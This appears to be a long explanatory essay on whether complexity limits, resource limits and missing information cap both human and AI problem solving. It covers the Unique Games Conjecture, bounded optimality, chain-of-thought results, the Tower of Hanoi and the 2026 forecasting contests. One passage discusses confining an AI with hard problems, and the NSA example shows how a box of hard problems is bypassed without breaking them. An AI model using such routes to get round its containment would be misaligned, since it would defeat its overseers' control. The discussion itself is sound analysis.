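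The new method makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into satisfiability adds too many variables.

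Even a usable theoretical advance can make very little practical difference. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For a list of n numbers, the classic method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and a new one in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) takes about 2^(0.49n). With 2⁶⁰ steps and no extra overhead, the new method would raise the length of the longest solvable list from 120 numbers to 122. On problems like this one, more intelligence may help little, as Naam argued.

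### Small advantages and many copies

Small advantages can matter a lot in competition, which counts against the fourth premise. In Branwen's example, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882. At those ratings, Komodo would be expected to score about 94 percent in single games. If every game had a winner, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Branwen also notes that a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever. Extra neurons apparently bring diminishing returns, yet humans, who have about 113 times as many as a cat, have remade much of the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of ability, but the example shows that diminishing returns can still have large consequences.

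Contrary to the fifth premise, advantages also accumulate, as they do for an investor who earns one percentage point more than others every year. The sixth premise overlooks how easily people can copy software. A world-class Go player takes many years to train, while a trained program can run on another computer immediately. A million copies of an AI could change a great deal even if the AI was no better than a person at any single task.

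Copying is also a problem for Naam's calculation about self-improvement. An AI that can copy itself can always produce a mind as intelligent as itself, so its successors need not get worse. Naam's model is better read as a claim that each further improvement requires more computation than the last. Progress then slows if computation is fixed, but an AI or its owners might acquire more.

Branwen's objections defeat the argument that complexity must keep AI near human level. They don't establish how far above that level AI will get, and Branwen doesn't claim that they do. Estimating that would require measuring how much performance on particular tasks improves with additional computation, and what the improvement is worth.

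### Where approximation stops

Approximation is a common way around NP-hardness, so it matters how good an approximation a fast method can guarantee. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms and separate as many as possible of the pairs who dislike each other. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of these pairs on average.

Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. It represents each guest by an arrow in a space of many dimensions and points the arrows of hostile guests as far apart as possible, which a computer can do efficiently. It then cuts the space in two at random and puts the guests on one side in one room and the rest in the other. On average, this separates at least 87.8 percent as many hostile pairs as the best possible division, whatever the guest list. For three decades nobody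 found a fast method with a better guarantee.

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, offered an explanation. It concerns puzzles in which each item gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can pick a colour for one item, follow the rules, and try another colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that puzzles become extremely hard when a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell puzzles where 99 percent of the rules can hold from puzzles where at most 1 percent can. The same would be true for any two fixed percentages, as long as the first is strictly between 50 and 100 and the second is strictly between 0 and 50. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*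 (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question of the field.

OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a computer-checked version. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the kind of method Goemans and Williamson used. So unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a slightly better result in every case.

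The *OpenAI Math Collection* also includes direct proofs for particular problems, including Max-Cut and the problem of placing as few guards as possible at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A simple method for placing the guards is to pick any unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, and guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

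If P and NP differ, neither people nor any future AI will have a fast method that always finds a room plan at least 88 percent as good as the best one. Both may still do much better on a particular guest list. The limits vary by problem. For travelling salesman tours on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods in the 1990s that get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, though smaller percentages take more work.

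### Is human-like AI itself too hard to find?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no efficient method can do it. Iris van Rooij, the lead author, also studied people's travelling salesman tours.

The imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as needed of situations and what people do in them. From these, Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves appropriately more often than chance. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s the set appropriate in situation s, a program that picks at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program only has to beat this by a margin that does not shrink too fast as the situations become more complex, and the search for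 it is allowed to fail often.

The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists already knew to be hard. A source produces examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could solve this problem efficiently by running the method on the examples and testing whether the resulting program beat chance. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve the problem, so Ingenia's learning method cannot exist.

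Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires a method that learns from any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, but Ingenia only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs are very different from random dots. If the argument worked, it would also prove that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is easy. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability puzzle hard because satisfiability in general is hard.

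One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any algorithm, including some whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the method. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that their written steps might make the algorithm much easier to learn.

This seems decisive against the published conclusion, though Guerzhoy stresses that it does not prove the opposite. Learning human-like behaviour could still be intractable, but a proof would have to rely on the structure of that behaviour. Even then, it would show only that such an AI is hard to find, and would not limit what the AI could solve once found.

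### Hard problems as walls

The engineer Keith Adams, who helped set up Facebook's AI laboratory, defends a broader role for complexity. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) objects that predictions about superintelligence depend on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, whereas hardness does. A hard problem remains hard however clever the solver is, so Adams expects natural problems to limit any AI much as they limit people. Where they do not, engineers could impose limits using hard problems, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve one to read a message.

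Adams is right that cleverness cannot produce a fast method where none exists. But one solver can still be far ahead of another under the same limit, as happens when the number of steps grows as n³. A solver may also be able to avoid the hard problem. Branwen notes that the US National Security Agency rarely needed to break the mathematics of a cipher, because it could intercept computers in the post, plant faults in software or obtain keys through the courts. A box made from hard problems would have to block such routes too.

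Adams also relies on experts' confidence that certain problems are hard, and that confidence has a mixed record. Many results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an algorithm refuted six months after Adams wrote. Many of Dana Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for years, and it turned out to be true. The belief that P and NP differ has better support than either of these had. As Computational Complexity points out, the algorithm does not come close to giving comparable savings for all of NP, and a polynomial-time method would have to be faster still.

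## Why do people and AI systems run out of different resources?

The limits described by complexity theory apply to every solver, but people and AI systems often fail for other reasons before reaching them. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head will probably run out of memory long before running out of time. A program learning to recognise a rare bird may have plenty of memory and time but too few photographs. Research on bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited resources decide and solve problems, explains why such differences lead solvers to use different methods and so to fail on different problems.

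### Good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house. Offers come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. To get the best price, the seller would need to know every future offer. The seller can instead set an acceptable price, $15,000 in Simon's example, and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

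Chess players do something similar. In a typical middle-game position, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon tried looking only for a clearly winning position and for replies that might prevent it. In two test positions, he had fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

Economists at the time usually assumed that people know all their options, can work out the consequences, and can compare the results on a single scale. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalled two Milwaukee officials in the 1930s who could do none of this. They agreed on the aims of the city's playgrounds but kept arguing over whether to spend money on maintenance or play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each, but nobody could measure that. Simon thought decision makers in this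 position either find the best answer to a simplified problem or an adequate answer to a more realistic one.

### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing is one way for a limited solver to decide, but it may not be the best way given the solver's particular limits. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined what the best way would be in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A chess program that works everything out will choose the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. They therefore distinguished what is computable, meaning some program eventually gives the right output, from what is feasible on a particular machine, meaning some program gives it in time.

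A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running program l on machine M in the environments E, and "argmax" means the choice that makes this value largest. Only finitely many programs fit into a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

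The best program for a machine can depend on the machine's speed. Suppose three programs give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, respectively. If the machine has to act within four seconds, it should use the program with the worst answers, because the others would not finish in time. A machine twice as fast could finish the program with the best answers in 3.5 seconds and should use that one.

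### Value minus the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to human thought. Their central formula, slightly simplified, is

h* = argmax ( E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of using h] ), over all methods h that the brain can carry out,

where E means the expected value. In words, the best method is the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the expected cost of using it. The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. People do not have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found good methods for most everyday decisions, and that satisficing is the best method in some cases where it is costly to look further.

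The formula implies that the best method depends on how many points a solver loses per step. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points. A shortcut takes 10 steps and is right 80 percent of the time, while a full search takes 1,000 steps and is right 99 percent of the time. A person who loses 0.1 points per step should use the shortcut, which earns 80 − 1 = 79 points on average, because the full search earns 99 − 100 = −1. A computer that loses 0.0001 points per step should use the full search, which earns 98.9 points on average, compared with just under 80 for the shortcut.

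In a thousand such problems, the computer would fail on about 10 and the person on about 200. If these failures were unrelated, the person would solve about eight of the 10 problems the computer failed on. The strict inclusion claim would then be false, even though the computer is far better overall. The weak claim would also be false, because the computer's failure on a problem would not change the person's chances of solving it. Both claims depend on whether the computer and the person tend to fail on the same problems.

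People and AI systems do not always use the best method available to them. Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how close people come, and in some tests of perception people gather more evidence than is worthwhile before they decide. When a prediction fails, researchers can also revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, which makes the theory hard to refute unless they measure these separately. Training an AI does not guarantee the best program for its hardware either. Some human and AI failures could therefore be avoided with a better method and no extra resources.

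### Who is short of what

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to three limits. People have little time, one brain each, and no way to copy its contents to anyone else. Even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion word fragments, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Later models have trained on much more.

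| Resource | Unaided people | Language models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory while working | A few items at once, unless they have paper | A long but limited context (the text that a model can take into account at once) |
| Experience | Less than a million hours | Vast, but thin on subjects with few records |
| Learning on the job | Often quick, and can last for years | Works within the context, but seldom lasts unless software saves notes |
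| Sharing knowledge | Slow, through speech, writing and teaching | Fast, by copying files |
| Extra thinking | Takes time and attention from other things | Takes computing time that someone has to pay for |

AI models are weak at learning on the job because their parameters usually stay fixed after training. A new employee gradually learns a company's software, but a model starts each job with only its training and whatever notes it receives.

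Rubik's cube shows how much such differences can change the best method. Computers have established that no position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little pattern to them, so a program looks them up in a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. Their method takes about 30 extra moves but fits in a short booklet, which makes it better for a person but not for a program with enough memory. Griffiths suggests that Go experts similarly found some AI moves alien because the programs chose them for a small expected advantage many turns later, with no subgoal that the experts could see.

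Griffiths describes the problems people face as a subset of those machines might face, because machines can face them with or without the human limits. This differs from the inclusion claim, which is about the problems each can solve. For example, a machine that succeeds at a task after a million examples may still fail at it after only three.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Resource limits help explain this example of Moravec's paradox. People lack the reliable memory needed for the many small steps of multiplication. Recognising a cat requires a good method for interpreting images, which people are born ready to learn but engineers took decades to find.

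The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which has had much longer to improve old skills, such as seeing and moving, than new ones, such as formal reasoning. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* accepts part of this but points out that basic communication is also old, and computers exchange information far faster than people do. It therefore adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well if others of its species cannot.

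Epoch AI estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one advanced AI chip. That adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use more computation than that, and far more data than a person does. So where people still do better, their brains must be using better algorithms. Evolution must have improved the brain's general design and ways of learning rather than set each of its roughly 100 trillion connections, because the human genome has only about three billion base pairs.

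The account also suggests that machines will master a skill early if excellent people are much better at it than average people, because nearly everyone is good at the skills that evolution has optimized most. Epoch AI expected AI to take over much of mathematics and programming before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 fits this forecast, but the argument is partly circular. Epoch AI takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence that evolution found much better methods for them, and then uses those methods to explain the poor performance. Epoch AI itself calls this picture speculative.

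### Multiplying without paper

To multiply 4,827 by 3,916, a person can multiply 4,827 by 6, 10, 900 and 3,000 and add the results:

28,962 + 48,270 + 4,344,300 + 14,481,000 = 18,902,532.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and some carrying. A person with paper never has to remember more than a digit or two, but without it they have to hold a running total in their head while working out the next line, and most people will lose one or the other. Two ten-digit numbers require 100 products and ten lines.

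A language model that must answer at once has all eight digits in its context, but it can do only a limited amount of computation before it starts its answer. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word fragment. The model also writes its answer from left to right, and the leading digits depend on carries from further right. It therefore has to do much of the multiplication in a single pass, before it has written anything. If it may write out the four lines first, each pass has much less to do, and later passes can use the earlier results.

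The person runs out of memory, while the model runs out of consecutive steps. Writing helps with both problems, and a calculator removes them.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. Each step is one word fragment, which the transformer writes and then reads as part of its input. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input.

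| Written steps allowed | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit a circuit of fixed depth |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also any task of tracking a fixed set of states through a list |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and asks for their final order. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before, so the obvious method takes one step per rearrangement. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that researchers widely believe no circuit of fixed depth can handle every number of rearrangements. A transformer can do so if it writes down the current order after each one.

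The main idea of Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine with each fragment it writes. It can then continue a long calculation by reading what it has already written, just as Turing's forgetful clerk reads the notes from earlier sittings.

These results concern what a somewhat idealised transformer could compute with the right parameters, not what it will learn in training. They also do not prove that models must fail at multiplication, since circuits of fixed depth can multiply. A model that gets a product wrong in one pass may have too few layers, or training may not have found the right method. Although P includes many problems, Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for so many steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

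Experiments suggest that trained models depend on their written steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on problems like the one with the cups. With written steps, the models were right at every length tested, but when the researchers erased those steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, erasing the steps lowered the accuracy of larger open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual fragments lowered it as much as erasing the steps did.

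The mathematics results are harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems. A finished chain often states the answer, so part of the loss may come from deleting that answer. The extra work also doesn't have to appear in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes models that perform more steps in sequence by feeding their internal results back through the network.

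### The Tower of Hanoi

Writing out the steps creates its own problems when a solution is very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

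*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, on this and other puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the models began well but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, where they broke the rules or repeated earlier positions. They also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' reasoning breaks down.

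Some critics blamed the failures on the length of the answers. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has only about an 8 percent chance of getting all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right. Models normally choose each word fragment partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues tested one of them, DeepSeek-R1, with the randomness turned off. It still failed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without it. Their results on a river-crossing puzzle are stronger evidence against the critics' explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 failed on a version that takes only 11 moves. At 99 percent accuracy per move, it should have succeeded about nine times in ten.

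*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that a long solution does not make a problem difficult. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a puzzle with a shorter solution may require search. In a preliminary test, four models wrote a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 word fragments. They could therefore state the method, though they had probably seen the program before because it is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues had tested a different ability, which was carrying out the method.

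The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought the experiments exposed a serious weakness in AI, acknowledged that many people also make mistakes on this puzzle with eight disks. His observation didn't come from a matched experiment, and the conditions would matter a great deal. With real disks, a person can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only other legal move in between. They can see the current position on the pegs. Without pegs or paper, they would have to remember where all eight disks were for 255 moves, and probably few people could do that.

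Later systems got much further by dividing up the work. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. This was a change of harness, like the one that raised a model's score on ARC Prize's puzzles. AI systems in late 2026 can also usually run code, so they can write the short program and have a computer make the moves.

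### Do the same programs confuse people and machines?

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, directly compared the failures of people and language models. An earlier study had asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short programs. The researchers had made some of the programs confusing by replacing helpful names with meaningless or misleading ones, scrambling the order in which the code appeared to run, or combining meaningless names with scrambling. Le and colleagues gave seven language models the same 20 tasks in the same five versions.

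The students answered correctly about 40 percent of the time on the original programs and 31 percent on the most confusing ones. The best model, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, scored 64 percent on the original programs and 56 percent on the most confusing ones. The correlation between human and model accuracy across tasks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three models.

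This is some evidence for the weak inclusion claim, but only for reasoning models and only on this kind of task. Even a correlation of 0.47 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in how tasks rank by difficulty. The model with that correlation was also right only about 4 percent of the time, so a model's difficulty ranking can resemble people's even when the model is much worse at the tasks. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones (56 percent versus 40 percent), and no model showed this pattern. There were few such students, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

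The models also appeared to be limited by the number of steps they could take rather than by memory. The strongest reasoning models beat the students when they could write freely, but their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers let them write only a few word fragments. Asking models to remember an unrelated item while they worked made almost no difference.

All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer and were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The effect of the limit on writing may well carry over to larger models, because they also have a fixed number of layers, though they could do more in each pass. The correlations are less likely to carry over. If a model solved nearly all of these tasks, it would have too few failures to compare with the students', and researchers would need harder programs to test whether the failures still overlap.

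## Are some problems closed to both because the needed information is missing?

A student predicting what a short program will print has all the information needed, because the code determines the answer. If the student gets it wrong, more time or memory might help. Neither would help anyone predict next week's lottery numbers. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and in a fair draw nothing that anyone can learn beforehand makes one more likely than another, so even the most skilled forecaster would do no better than a child.

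Most forecasts fall in between. An economist predicting next year's inflation has plenty of relevant evidence, but not enough to be sure. Irreducible uncertainty is the doubt that remains after someone has used all the available evidence as well as possible, so it depends on what evidence is available. A coin toss seems random, for example, but the mathematician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a machine that tosses a coin the same way every time, and the coin always lands the same side up.

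### The best possible score

Suppose that a candidate has a 0.7 probability of winning an election, given everything that anyone could know today. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 will score 0.3² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. The expected score is

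0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

No other forecast does better on average. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part of the expected score is the same for every forecaster, human or machine. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If the chance of a win is 70 percent, someone who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. Someone who is certain of a win has an expected score of 0.30, even though they score a perfect zero whenever the win happens.

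In practice nobody knows p, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters have reached the limit. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, but good calibration doesn't show that they have reached it. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 on average, but someone who also looks at the sky can do better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters could clearly improve in those areas, and may be able to in the others too.

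### Two weeks of weather

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run, typing 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month the resemblance disappeared. The equations involved no chance, so the divergence came entirely from the three digits Lorenz had left off.

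Errors in forecasts of real weather also grow, and nobody can measure every cubic metre of air. If errors double at a steady rate, halving the initial error extends the forecast by only one doubling time, much as a faster computer helps little with a problem whose running time grows exponentially. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gains in the atmosphere are even smaller. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so measuring ever smaller features adds less and less time. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead, and that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend today's forecasts by up to five days.

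AI has improved forecasts within that limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested, in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Forecasters had therefore not been getting all they could from the available data. The limit is also uncertain. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used hindsight to find the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast the best forecasts. With those conditions, its forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But forecasters don't have that information in advance, and AI weather models may underestimate how fast small errors grow.

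### Predicting children's lives

Social scientists have much weaker theories than meteorologists, but they might hope that rich data would make up for this. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020, using a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also had six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and they had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

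The 160 teams used many different statistical and machine-learning methods, and none predicted well. The organisers measured success on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than from guessing the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

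The size of the errors depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on which method they used. One would expect this if the data lacked something important, such as an illness or a helpful teacher after age nine. The result also resembles the weak inclusion claim, since different solvers tended to fail on the same cases. However, the challenge didn't compare people with AI.

A shortage of examples may also be part of the explanation. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, around one family for every six variables, so the data could have contained patterns that nobody could learn from so few examples. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that missing information and too few examples can both make lives hard to predict. A larger study might help with the shortage of examples, but it would not include events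 that had yet to happen.

### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks. Chess is one of them, because speed matters so much. They think that in many other areas, the outcome is partly random and people already perform close to the best possible level.

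On this basis, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The condition about self-interest matters because some tests of AI persuasion only ask people whether they believe a claim, or whether they will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

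Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their predictions are not fully precise. For instance, people are often badly calibrated, and it is unclear whether an AI that outperformed them only by being better calibrated would count against the predictions. A reply titled *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions and predicts that events will refute them. Forecasting contests in 2026 provide a fairly direct test of the prediction about forecasting.

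### The forecasting contests of 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal online forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won the Cup for the first time in the summer contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP reported that another AI came second.

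This is impressive, but each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Alexander stresses the role of luck. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be lucky as well as skilful. Some human entrants may also have consulted AI, so the contest is not a reliable comparison between AI and unaided people.

A separate Metaculus comparison reduces the role of luck by pooling forecasts. In each recent season, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots have answered the same questions. Metaculus chose the spring bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores, where a negative number means the professionals did better.

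| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the teams assigned to the actual outcomes. A score of −20 means roughly that the professionals gave the outcomes about 22 percent more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026, which covered questions from May to August, the difference was about a quarter of one percent. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

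The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But their score on this test dates from 2024, so comparing it with the scores of newer AI systems requires a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

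Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably argues that AI systems anchored to the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, will overreact to news when the traders do. It also cites the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's contests, but this is less convincing because those leads had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

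### Why a tie is hard to interpret

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that AI and people should tie. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. But a tie would also occur if AI were on its way past people, so a tie at one point in time doesn't show whether both have reached the same limit.

The results also do not establish that the teams were exactly equal. In the spring contest, which had 99 shared questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

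Later scores could help show whether people and AI share a ceiling. If they do, the bots' score should stay close to zero even as AI improves at other things. If AI is overtaking people, the score should become clearly positive and keep rising. With questions as variable as those in the spring, a ten-point lead would be obvious after one contest of that size, but narrowing the margin of error to one point either way would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 contests.

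Some evidence already suggests that at least one team had not reached the limit. Two forecasters who used the same evidence perfectly would give the same probability on every question, but the spring confidence interval implies that the gap between the teams' scores typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 60 percent chance and a 50 percent chance. At least one team must therefore have been missing something on many questions. Both could still have been near the limit, because small errors have little effect on the expected score. In the election example, saying 0.6 instead of 0.7 worsens it by only 0.01.

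Researchers could test this by averaging the two teams' forecasts. Suppose the candidate's true chances are 0.7, but people put them at 0.6 and the AI puts them at 0.8. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.22, while their average, 0.7, has the best possible expected score, 0.21. If such averages reliably beat both teams, neither team is at the limit.

Even a long run of ties between AI and human forecasters would not prove that missing information limits both, because AI systems might stall near human level simply because they learn from human forecasts. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Market prices may already contain nearly all the useful information, or the AI systems may rely on them too heavily to find what the prices miss.

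As of December 2026, the prediction about forecasting has therefore barely held. AI has beaten individual people in an open contest but has not clearly beaten a team of professionals. The questions in the team comparison also ranged from Tesla's deliveries to elections, so they tested more than geopolitics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters but now thinks it is close. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI equals or beats top people on ordinary questions. Alexander is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

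### Getting more information

A forecaster who has reached the limit can still look for new evidence. Suppose that someone commissions a poll about the candidate with a 0.7 chance of winning. There is a 60 percent chance that the poll will be encouraging, which would raise the probability to 0.9, and a 40 percent chance that it will be discouraging, which would lower it to 0.4. The best possible expected Brier score is then

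0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15,

down from 0.21. An improvement that no amount of thought could have produced is now available for the price of a poll. The same principle may help to explain why, as Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports, bots that drew on more separate research sources scored better.

Some information is lost, such as the exact words of most of Sophocles' plays, and neither people nor AI systems can recover it by reasoning alone. Someone would have to find a copy. But in science and engineering, people and AI systems can often get the information they lack by running an experiment, so they are limited by how much it costs and how long it takes.

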